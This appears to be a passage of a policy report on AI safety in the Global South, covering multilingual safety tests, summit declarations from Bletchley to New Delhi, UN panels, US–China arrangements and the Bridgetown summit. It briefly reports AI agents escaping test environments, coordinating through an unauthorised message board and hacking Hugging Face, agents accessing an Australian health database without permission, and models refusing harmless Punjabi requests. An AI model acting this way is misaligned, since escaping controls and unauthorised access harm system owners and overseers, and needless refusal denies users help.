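The 12 versions of a request all received the same label only 12.8 percent of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as different judgements in nearly 90 percent of cases when the language changes, which makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a single different label among the 12 breaks the agreement. If each response independently had an 84 percent chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would get it only about one time in eight. A safe answer and a refusal also count as different labels, though neither is harmful. The consistency scores for individual models, which range from 58 to 85 percent, are a better guide.

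Models also refused harmless requests. A small model from the French company Mistral refused 61.6 percent of those in Punjabi. A patient who is refused an answer to an ordinary question misses out on the model's help, so one poorly trained model can fail by both framings' standards.

Models are not always safest in English. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) describes a test of social bias in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and a mix of Hindi and English. Open models were least biased in English, while closed models were most biased in it. Knowing how a model behaves in a language therefore requires testing it in that language.

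There is much less evidence on Caribbean languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) includes a statement that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages "from African languages to Caribbean creoles", but it gives no scores for any creole.

A model can also endanger someone by misunderstanding them. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at an event. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some local languages use a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency, even if it refused every harmful request.

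### What the UN panel advises and who runs the tests

The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit on AI safety. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting open models or building new ones. It considers the wider productivity gains from frontier models uncertain, but sees benefits in narrower systems for particular tasks. It also finds that good local data can serve many later projects, although such data receives the least investment.

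The Panel treats testing as part of AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, explains that test sets developed with native speakers let countries see how a system performs in their own languages. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the Panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Many rich countries don't routinely test systems before deployment either. Boechat cites OECD figures that 83 percent of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require risk assessments before deployment.

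The Panel suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by choosing narrower systems or adapting open models, provided that frontier models have effective guardrails. This is convincing for a tool that only reads eye scans, which cannot write a fraudulent email, but less so for a general chatbot built on a small open model, given the African results.

Countries can share the work of testing. In 2025, members of an international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that evaluate advanced models, ran a joint exercise led by Singapore. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language, which is a reason for caution about every result above.

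Kenya belongs to the network, and in February 2026 its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called Kenya the only member from the Global South. UN Trade and Development's definition of the Global South also includes Singapore, another member, though it is far richer than most countries in that group. Thigo's statement implies that neither India nor Brazil was a member.

The Panel observes in Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so membership in the network does not guarantee good evidence. A country outside the network usually depends on those same developers and on whatever the members publish.

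### Harms already on record

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, most of them in English. An editor in New York is much more likely to hear about a deepfake of an American senator than about a voice-cloning scam against a trader in Kano, a mostly Hausa-speaking city in Nigeria. Police records don't fill the gap, because in Interpol's 2025 assessment of cyberthreats in Africa, only 30 percent of countries reported having a system for recording cyber incidents. A low count for a country could therefore mean either that few incidents happened or that they weren't recorded.

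The cases from Ghana and Zimbabwe in this table come from Segun and colleagues.

| Harm | Example | Who recorded it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Large scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, which voice cloning could make more effective | Researchers who study the centres | The scams are real, but the contribution of AI is partly a forecast |
| Election manipulation | A self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election | OpenAI, which banned the accounts | It covers one company's product and gives no effect on votes |
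| Surveillance | Facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe | Local activists | They fear misuse, but the record contains no proven case |
| Cyberattack | A hacker used Anthropic's Claude to help steal Mexican government records | Gambit Security, a private firm | Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in |
| Data work | Kenyan workers labelled violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor for less than $2 an hour | Time magazine, in 2023 | One contractor, with no count for the whole industry |

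Segun and colleagues also write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people probably wrote most of the wartime hate speech themselves. Software that recommends posts may have helped spread it, but a new test of chatbots would not address that spread.

The Panel's July report finds that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to misuse because countries there have less capacity to limit the damage, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). This is plausible, since a bank with few security staff will recover more slowly from the same attack. But existing incident records can't show how much more often such attacks happen there.

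The Kenyan case also shows that a model could score well on a safety test even if the work of making it safer harmed people. The workers read disturbing text so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep similar material from ChatGPT's users. The filter may have protected millions of people, but many of the workers described lasting distress.

### Orembo's objection to testing models

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that tests of this kind target the wrong risks. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution puts a system to use. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit score that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme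 that citizens cannot really refuse, and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal.

In her view, a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm elsewhere because the people and institutions around it are different. Safety rules tend to rely on working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and an active press. If a British company publishes a worrying test result, a journalist may report it and a regulator may act, but the same disclosure achieves little in a country where nobody has the power or staff to respond.

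*Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports similar complaints from discussions held before India's AI summit. Speakers there contrasted regulation that weighs the likelihood and severity of harm with regulation based on rights that nobody may trade away. A welfare system that wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand might be acceptable under the first approach, but the second would still entitle the rejected applicant to an appeal.

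Orembo's distinction is less clear for language. She cites the Panel's finding that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, and calls this a failure that frontier tests rarely catch. But the error is in the model, and a tester could find it before any clinic installed the system. Better model tests would therefore address part of her complaint, though they could not reveal that the welfare office has nobody to hear appeals.

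The main reply to her argument is that frontier risks reach countries that had no part in creating them. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) accessed outside computer systems without permission, including an Australian government health database. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), Bengio argues that the conditions for loss of control came together that summer in a real system, not just in a laboratory. A poorer country could suffer a similar intrusion and have far fewer people able to detect it.

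allAfrica reports that in Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a frontier AI laboratory should have to pay if its AI agent broke into one of her country's banks. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. The switch would help if the dangerous system was one that Barbados had bought, but it would not stop an agent attacking from a computer abroad.

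Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns, so the dispute is largely about how much attention each kind of risk gets. Her strongest point is that if laboratories in a few rich countries do nearly all the testing, they will find the dangers they look for, which are unlikely to include credit scores for Kenyan market traders. The speakers in Delhi wanted local standards as well as cross-border incident reporting and common safety thresholds, which would cover both kinds of risk.

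### Two Southern plans

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African agenda with five parts:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Some of this work has begun with *AfriGuard*, which Segun also helped produce. It covers ten languages and draws on the agenda to define its types of harm. But Orembo was still calling for a regional institute in July 2026. She thinks the African Union could pool scarce experts, because most of the continent's 54 countries could not staff an institute alone. She also wants civil society groups involved, since they often hear of harms long before those harms appear in any official record.

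The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began in Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its founders include the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio, and two Indian organisations, the research group Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras. It planned five projects for its first year: multilingual tests, a classification of harms to women for use in incident reports, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools serve health workers.

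The purchasing project may matter most, because it would attach consequences to test results. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government that refused to buy untested systems would create a penalty, at least for companies that want to sell to it.

Both plans face a problem of scale. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the research group Masakhane was working on 50 of them, according to Chenai Chair, director of its language hub. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Sharing tests would save money, but a shared test in Swahili could still miss a dialect or a local medical term.

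### What each framing misses

A health ministry that put risk first and relied on the leading safety institutes might learn whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, but not whether it could correctly interpret what a woman in labour told it. The ministry could also reject a useful system because of a danger that local staff could manage, or overlook the labellers who made the system safe for its users. These failures result from what the institutes choose to test, and a risk-focused framing could address all of them if people in more countries helped make that choice.

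A ministry that put capability first might count the clinics it had connected and postpone testing. The system's mistakes would then recur at every new clinic. The small open models that a poor country can most easily run itself are also often the weakest in its languages. More staff and computers would help only if some were assigned to checking the system and handling complaints.

The ministry has most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. It could ask for results from tests in the languages its patients speak, notice before the model changes, and a person who must answer reports of harm. Such a contract wouldn't bind a company whose agent broke into the ministry's records from abroad, and a small country is unlikely to control that company without help from other governments.

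## How summits and United Nations talks changed between 2023 and 2026

Since 2023, governments have met at four AI summits and a growing number of UN meetings, but they have not agreed on any binding rule for the companies that build frontier AI. At the first summit, at Bletchley, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the text they endorsed at the fourth, in New Delhi, does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Warnings returned to international talks in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and by then some came from small developing countries.

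### Four summit texts compared

Britain called its November 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit and invited China as well as its allies. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. Their joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), uses the word "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The participants were concerned about deliberate misuse of frontier models and about models that do not follow human intentions, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that developers of such models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but did not appoint anyone to check. In one sentence, they also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but they offered no money.

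The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official goals. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the declaration, which Digital Watch reproduces in *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. Singapore was the only one of the ten countries in the Global South, even by UN Trade and Development's broad definition. In an annex, the leaders promised to cooperate on AI safety science. Their safety institutes later formed the network that tested models in Swahili and Telugu.

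The firmest commitments at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They pledged to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect the models' weights, and to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit. These pledges were specific enough for outsiders to check, and civil society groups released a tracker after the February 2025 deadline, but a company that broke its pledges risked only bad publicity.

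France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris that same month. Its final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), covers only civilian AI. Most of it concerns wider access, smaller digital divides, jobs and the environment. The signatories noted the earlier safety pledges but asked developers for no new ones. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the British government complained that the text did too little on national security.

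| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological threats, disinformation | A broad range of AI risks, in general terms | Threats to reliable information, market concentration, environmental cost | "Potential security aspects" and demands on energy |
| Duties on developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Detailed pledges by 16 companies | A reference to the earlier pledges | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
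| Access | Support for capacity-building, in one sentence | Inclusivity as one of three goals | A main priority | The main subject |
| Finance | No money | No money | A platform for public-interest AI | No money |

### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) calls New Delhi the first summit of the series in a developing country. Tens of thousands of people attended what India named the AI Impact Summit. Job losses and online abuse were among the subjects they discussed, but neither appears in the final text. India organised that text around seven pillars, which it called chakras. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) links each pillar to at least one voluntary initiative:

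| Pillar | What goes with it |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared store of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of AI research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
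| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient systems and a playbook on infrastructure |

The governments "take note of" most of these initiatives and "recognize" the others. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without promising to join or fund it. The text is therefore weak by the standards of both framings. Governments that came to New Delhi seeking affordable computing power got a voluntary charter, and those seeking limits on dangerous models got even less.

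A separate set of voluntary commitments was more useful. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes one of these commitments, on testing AI across languages and cultures, under which organisations and governments will develop datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages. This is as much safety work as development work, because many models respond much less safely in African languages. But participants keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods, so a ministry may not be able to compare two companies' results.

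The United States endorsed the New Delhi text a year after refusing to sign in Paris. The text gave American officials little to object to, since it respects national sovereignty, praises voluntary action by industry and creates no oversight body. American policy had barely changed. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a meeting in Washington that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly "the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

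Helberg, an American official, was using the capability-focused framing, but he wanted something very different from what many Southern governments want. He argued for partnerships among free-market economies and against countries trying to control every layer of their own technology. India and the South Centre, by contrast, ask for the means to build AI at home.

The reported number of endorsers rose over time. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, gives the 88 that India announced at the summit's close, which included international organisations as well as countries. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, counted 91 by March. The foreign ministry's list later reached 92, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund.

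### Why the warnings faded

The Global South's share of countries at the summits seems to have risen too little to explain why the summit text went from 18 mentions of risk at Bletchley to none in New Delhi. By UN Trade and Development's definition, and leaving out China, the Global South accounted for 12 of the 28 countries at Bletchley (43 percent) and about 46 of 90 in New Delhi (51 percent). The emphasis had also shifted a year earlier in Paris, although India's role as co-chair there may have contributed.

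The hosts' aims fit the sequence of summits better. Britain wanted to lead on safety. South Korea, where Samsung is based, added innovation. France wanted investment and had its own frontier AI developer, Mistral. India wanted wider access to AI and as many endorsements as possible, and the surest way to get endorsements was to leave out anything a large power might refuse.

A host's aims and framing are hard to separate, because a government that wants investment will describe AI as an opportunity. Paris is the most informative case because the host's aims and framing differed. France chose a framing built on inclusion and the environment, and that wording lost it the signatures of the two countries with which it most needed to agree on frontier AI.

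The change of government in Washington mattered too. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day. No framing that France could plausibly have chosen would have persuaded the new administration to accept duties on American developers.

Rivalry between the United States and China better explains what all four summit texts lack than how the summits changed. The two countries were already rivals when both endorsed the Bletchley text, and both endorsed the New Delhi text as well. No summit has come close to a limit on training, because neither country wants to limit its own developers while the other's continue.

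Commercial interests influenced policy mostly outside the summits. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Most of the pressure for the delay came from industry, and the EU was loosening its own rules while using the risk-focused framing abroad.

At the G7 summit of rich democracies in June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the leaders. The leaders then agreed on fairly concrete measures to protect children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, but did not mention the G7's own system for AI developers to report on their safety practices. Three months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common standards, so the omission is not clear evidence that the companies wanted silence on safety.

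### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

Leaders at the Seoul summit welcomed discussions on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In the compact, UN members committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

The resolution separates the Panel's work on evidence from the political discussion in the Dialogue, and neither body can make rules. The Panel's experts come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Its co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, declined to recommend policies in their first report, saying that this would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue's task is to "share best practices and lessons learned", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing session.

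Both mandates are also short. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel has three years, and the Dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. If either body needs several years to build trust, it may not have enough time.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first session in Geneva in July 2026. The agenda for the 163 delegations gave equal standing to four subjects: AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system of governance and warned against letting technology "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who accept an AI's code without reading it. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser representing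 the United States, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI promises much for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need sustained investment and access to technology.
- Everyone should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
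- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The AI divide has its own area in the summary. Safety had its own session in Geneva, and most groups other than governments had put it first in the consultation, but the summary includes only a brief mention of risks and the point about protecting children. Misuse and loss of control do not appear. The difference in coverage probably reflects where governments agreed more than what they cared about. Few delegations would object to investment in skills, while any sentence about testing frontier models would have met American opposition to global governance. The summary also records only what López and Tammsaar observed, and governments did not negotiate it line by line.

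The Geneva talks brought in countries that the summits had left out. Guterres later said that 111 of the 163 participants had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. He presumably meant international forums on AI, because every UN member could vote on the resolution that created the Dialogue. At a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts saw Geneva as the first real chance for Southern governments to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific problem.

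### The Security Council and the American–Chinese arrangement

The Security Council held a broad debate on AI in September 2025, under South Korea's presidency. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members raised military misuse, digital inequality and whether countries should govern AI together or separately. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council on a narrower subject. The Center on International Cooperation calls this meeting the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

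Events explain this shift better than any change in framing. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Council by video alongside Altman and Amodei. France argued that AI also gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would make it a matter of international security and therefore within the Council's remit.

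Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios replied that such worries about the technology were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He then offered allies and partners a share in its benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Developing countries have long asked for such a share, but Kratsios used the offer to argue against common rules.

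China called for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. However, China's stance commits it to little, because it has a veto in the UN Security Council and its general support for oversight does not require Chinese companies to let anyone inspect their models.

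The companies made the most detailed proposals. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify compliance, Xinhua reports. Altman asked for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of new threats. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. The Council meeting was a briefing, so its members had no text to vote on.

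Xi began a three-day visit to Washington on the same day. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely in these passages. Neither passage defines an incident or requires the governments to warn a third country. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds that the dialogue would cover benefits as well as risks.

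In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at the next round of talks, in Shenzhen, the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent stressed a different achievement, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

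Bessent's account leaves unclear which military decisions that agreement covers. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone firing on a single vehicle would involve a military decision, but perhaps not a major military action.

The United States and China cooperated despite their rivalry, but the rivalry shaped how they did so. In the same interview, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington had tightened its chip controls earlier that week. The two countries cooperated where an accident could hurt both of them and where no third party would supervise either. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same when they founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The arrangement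 could lower the risk of a disaster for a country like Barbados, but it gives such a country no say in the talks and no guarantee of a warning if an agent escapes.

### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Barbados, a small island state with no frontier developers, took up the subject Britain had chosen in 2023. The agenda excluded military AI and included a roundtable on access, inclusion and languages. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers planned for calls to action and pledges but no negotiated text. They expected about 150 people, but according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, more than 250 came.

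Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. This gap explains why a poor country might want such a meeting. The teams matter for both the risk and capability framings, because a country without one will be slow to notice that an AI agent has entered its tax records and will struggle to run any digital service safely. Mottley told the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

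The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, the demand that Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne stressed this part of the discussion, saying that the summit had heeded a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

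Mottley wants the power to cut off models to be "a condition of the sale", which would put it in a contract between a government and a supplier rather than in a summit declaration. The American order of June 2026 let the supplier's government end a service, and Mottley wants the customer to be able to end one too. One small market has little bargaining power over a frontier laboratory, but Caribbean governments that bought together would have more. Cutting off a model would also disrupt any hospitals and banks that had come to rely on it, so a government would need a fallback first.

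Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country access to a basic level of computing power through regional pools of AI chips. A pool would let several countries share machines that none of them could fully use alone. They would still depend on the companies that make the chips and the governments that license their export. Members would also have to agree on whose work goes first, which is easier for university research than for a hospital system that needs immediate responses.

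Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, something the South Centre also called for in Geneva. The Cartagena Protocol shows why a fund matters, because its members promised to help developing countries build institutions but set aside no specific amount. If financed, the fund would be a stronger commitment than anything in the New Delhi text. Its effect on safety would depend on the spending rules, since the same grant could pay for a chatbot in a thousand clinics or for people to test the chatbot in the patients' own languages.

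Guterres also asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. allAfrica reports that he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. That might get it past American objections to global governance, but the two countries where frontier developers work could also ignore it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of that year will fall under his successor.

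| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | Governments endorsed it; all its initiatives are voluntary |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | The General Assembly created both; neither can make rules |
| Geneva's areas of convergence | The co-chairs' own observations |
| American–Chinese incident channel | The two governments agreed to it in September; Bessent described it in November as still to come |
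| Bridgetown Call to Action | The summit issued it without a negotiation between governments |
| Risk framework and capacity fund | Proposals by Guterres |
| Regional computing pools | A proposal by participants in Bridgetown |
| Buyers' power to cut off models | A demand by Mottley |

### Weaker duties, more participants and a combined agenda

Critics of the newer summits say that they diluted safety. The texts support this, since between 2023 and February 2026 governments dropped a shared description of the dangers and a stated expectation of developers. No legal duties were lost, because the Bletchley declaration was not binding and the pledges at Seoul came from the companies themselves. Binding duties have come from the places where developers do business. Tanner and colleagues discuss a Californian law that requires reports on four categories of risk, and say that California and New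 York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

A shared description of danger is still useful because officials can cite it when they ask for budgets or draft laws. But if India had kept Bletchley's wording, the text would most likely have emphasized danger more, drawn fewer signatures and still lacked obligations. The framing seems to have changed what governments said and who signed, but to have had little effect on what developers must do.

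Participation clearly grew. Three African countries were at Bletchley, 12 are on the New Delhi list, and most of the world's countries then took part in Geneva. It is much less clear whether the newcomers gained influence, since the United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva and settled the incident channel directly with China. American and Chinese officials had already held separate talks on AI in May 2024, two years before the Dialogue first met, which suggests that the two powers did not move their serious talks elsewhere because participation had grown.

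The clearest sign of influence is that Barbados got incident teams, languages and conditions of sale onto the agenda of a safety meeting in Bridgetown. These topics had little place at Bletchley, though the Bridgetown meeting had no power to deliver any of them.

Safety and capacity now usually appear together, as they do in both the Dialogue's mandate and the Call to Action. Brad Smith of Microsoft raised both in a video message to Bridgetown, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. The combination makes sense for testing and incident response, because the same staff and equipment serve both purposes. It also gives governments that have never met a frontier developer a reason to support standards for frontier models.

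The drawback is that each government can deliver only the half it likes. A donor could pay for training courses without restricting its AI developers, or a Southern government could accept computers and never set up a testing unit. So far, the AI texts are vague about both limits and access, whereas the nuclear treaty was at least precise about limits.

A narrow ban of the kind Amodei proposed would avoid this problem, since a government needs no chips or grants to promise not to use AI to build biological weapons. But verifying the promise would take experts that most countries do not have. Unless someone pays for those experts, poorer governments will be able to trust a ban only on the word of the two countries whose companies it mainly concerns.

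## Which countries sign, vote for and join what

Alliances predict fairly well which international AI organisation a country joins. The way its government talks about AI is a better predictor than its alliances of whether its leader will sign an appeal about the dangers of frontier models. Some countries are hard to classify. Between June and September 2026, for example, Kazakhstan joined both an American-led partnership and a Chinese-led organisation, and backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI.

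### Two resolutions that nobody opposed

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on cooperation in AI capacity-building. Each resolution had more than 100 co-sponsors, with every region represented, and the two countries supported each other's texts. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and neither is binding.

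The two resolutions overlap a good deal, although their titles suggest that one is about risk and the other about capability. Much of the American text concerns digital divides and help for developing countries, and the Chinese text also endorses safe AI. They differ most in the provisions each sponsor could use later. The American text calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a provision Beijing can cite against American chip controls.

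When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, this shows only that no government objected strongly enough to request one. A government that dislikes a few paragraphs may keep quiet rather than ask for a vote, lose it and look hostile to development. Drafters also remove whatever might provoke a vote. The two resolutions therefore don't show which countries favor a risk-focused or a capability-focused framing. Texts that many governments declined to sign are more useful for that.

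### Five things a government could sign

| | Purpose | Force | Members or signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Capacity-building and cooperation on AI | A treaty that creates an organisation | 37 countries by early August 2026: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in Europe |
| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Non-binding declaration | 24 signatories, mostly in Europe, Asia and the Americas |
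| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Testing, incident reports and perhaps a new institution | Appeal by leaders | 20 countries at launch: 11 in Europe, 5 in Asia and the Middle East, 2 in Africa, plus Canada and Australia; also the European Commission |
| Paris Call | Shared evaluation of frontier models | Joint declaration with companies | 4 European countries, Canada and Bahrain |
| Council of Europe convention | AI that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Mostly European, with signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel |

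China proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), which relays a Chinese foreign ministry briefing.

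*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by the European standards project SESEC in China, lists WAICO's 37 members as of early August. Excluding China, 33 are in the Global South as UN Trade and Development defines it. They make up less than a quarter of the countries under that definition, and India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were not on the list. Xi Jinping nonetheless presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

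WAICO's aims include safe AI, but its three work priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. They do not include testing frontier models. Caixin Global reports that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Spread over about 140 countries, that is roughly seven places a year each, which would be useful to a health ministry but too few to staff a national regulator.

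The US State Department launched the **Pax Silica** partnership in December 2025. India joined in February 2026 on the sidelines of its own AI summit, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). Tanner and colleagues list ten partners that joined in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Kazakhstan, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the European Union. Five of the ten are Latin American and none is African. Bean supports the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but records complaints that it is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

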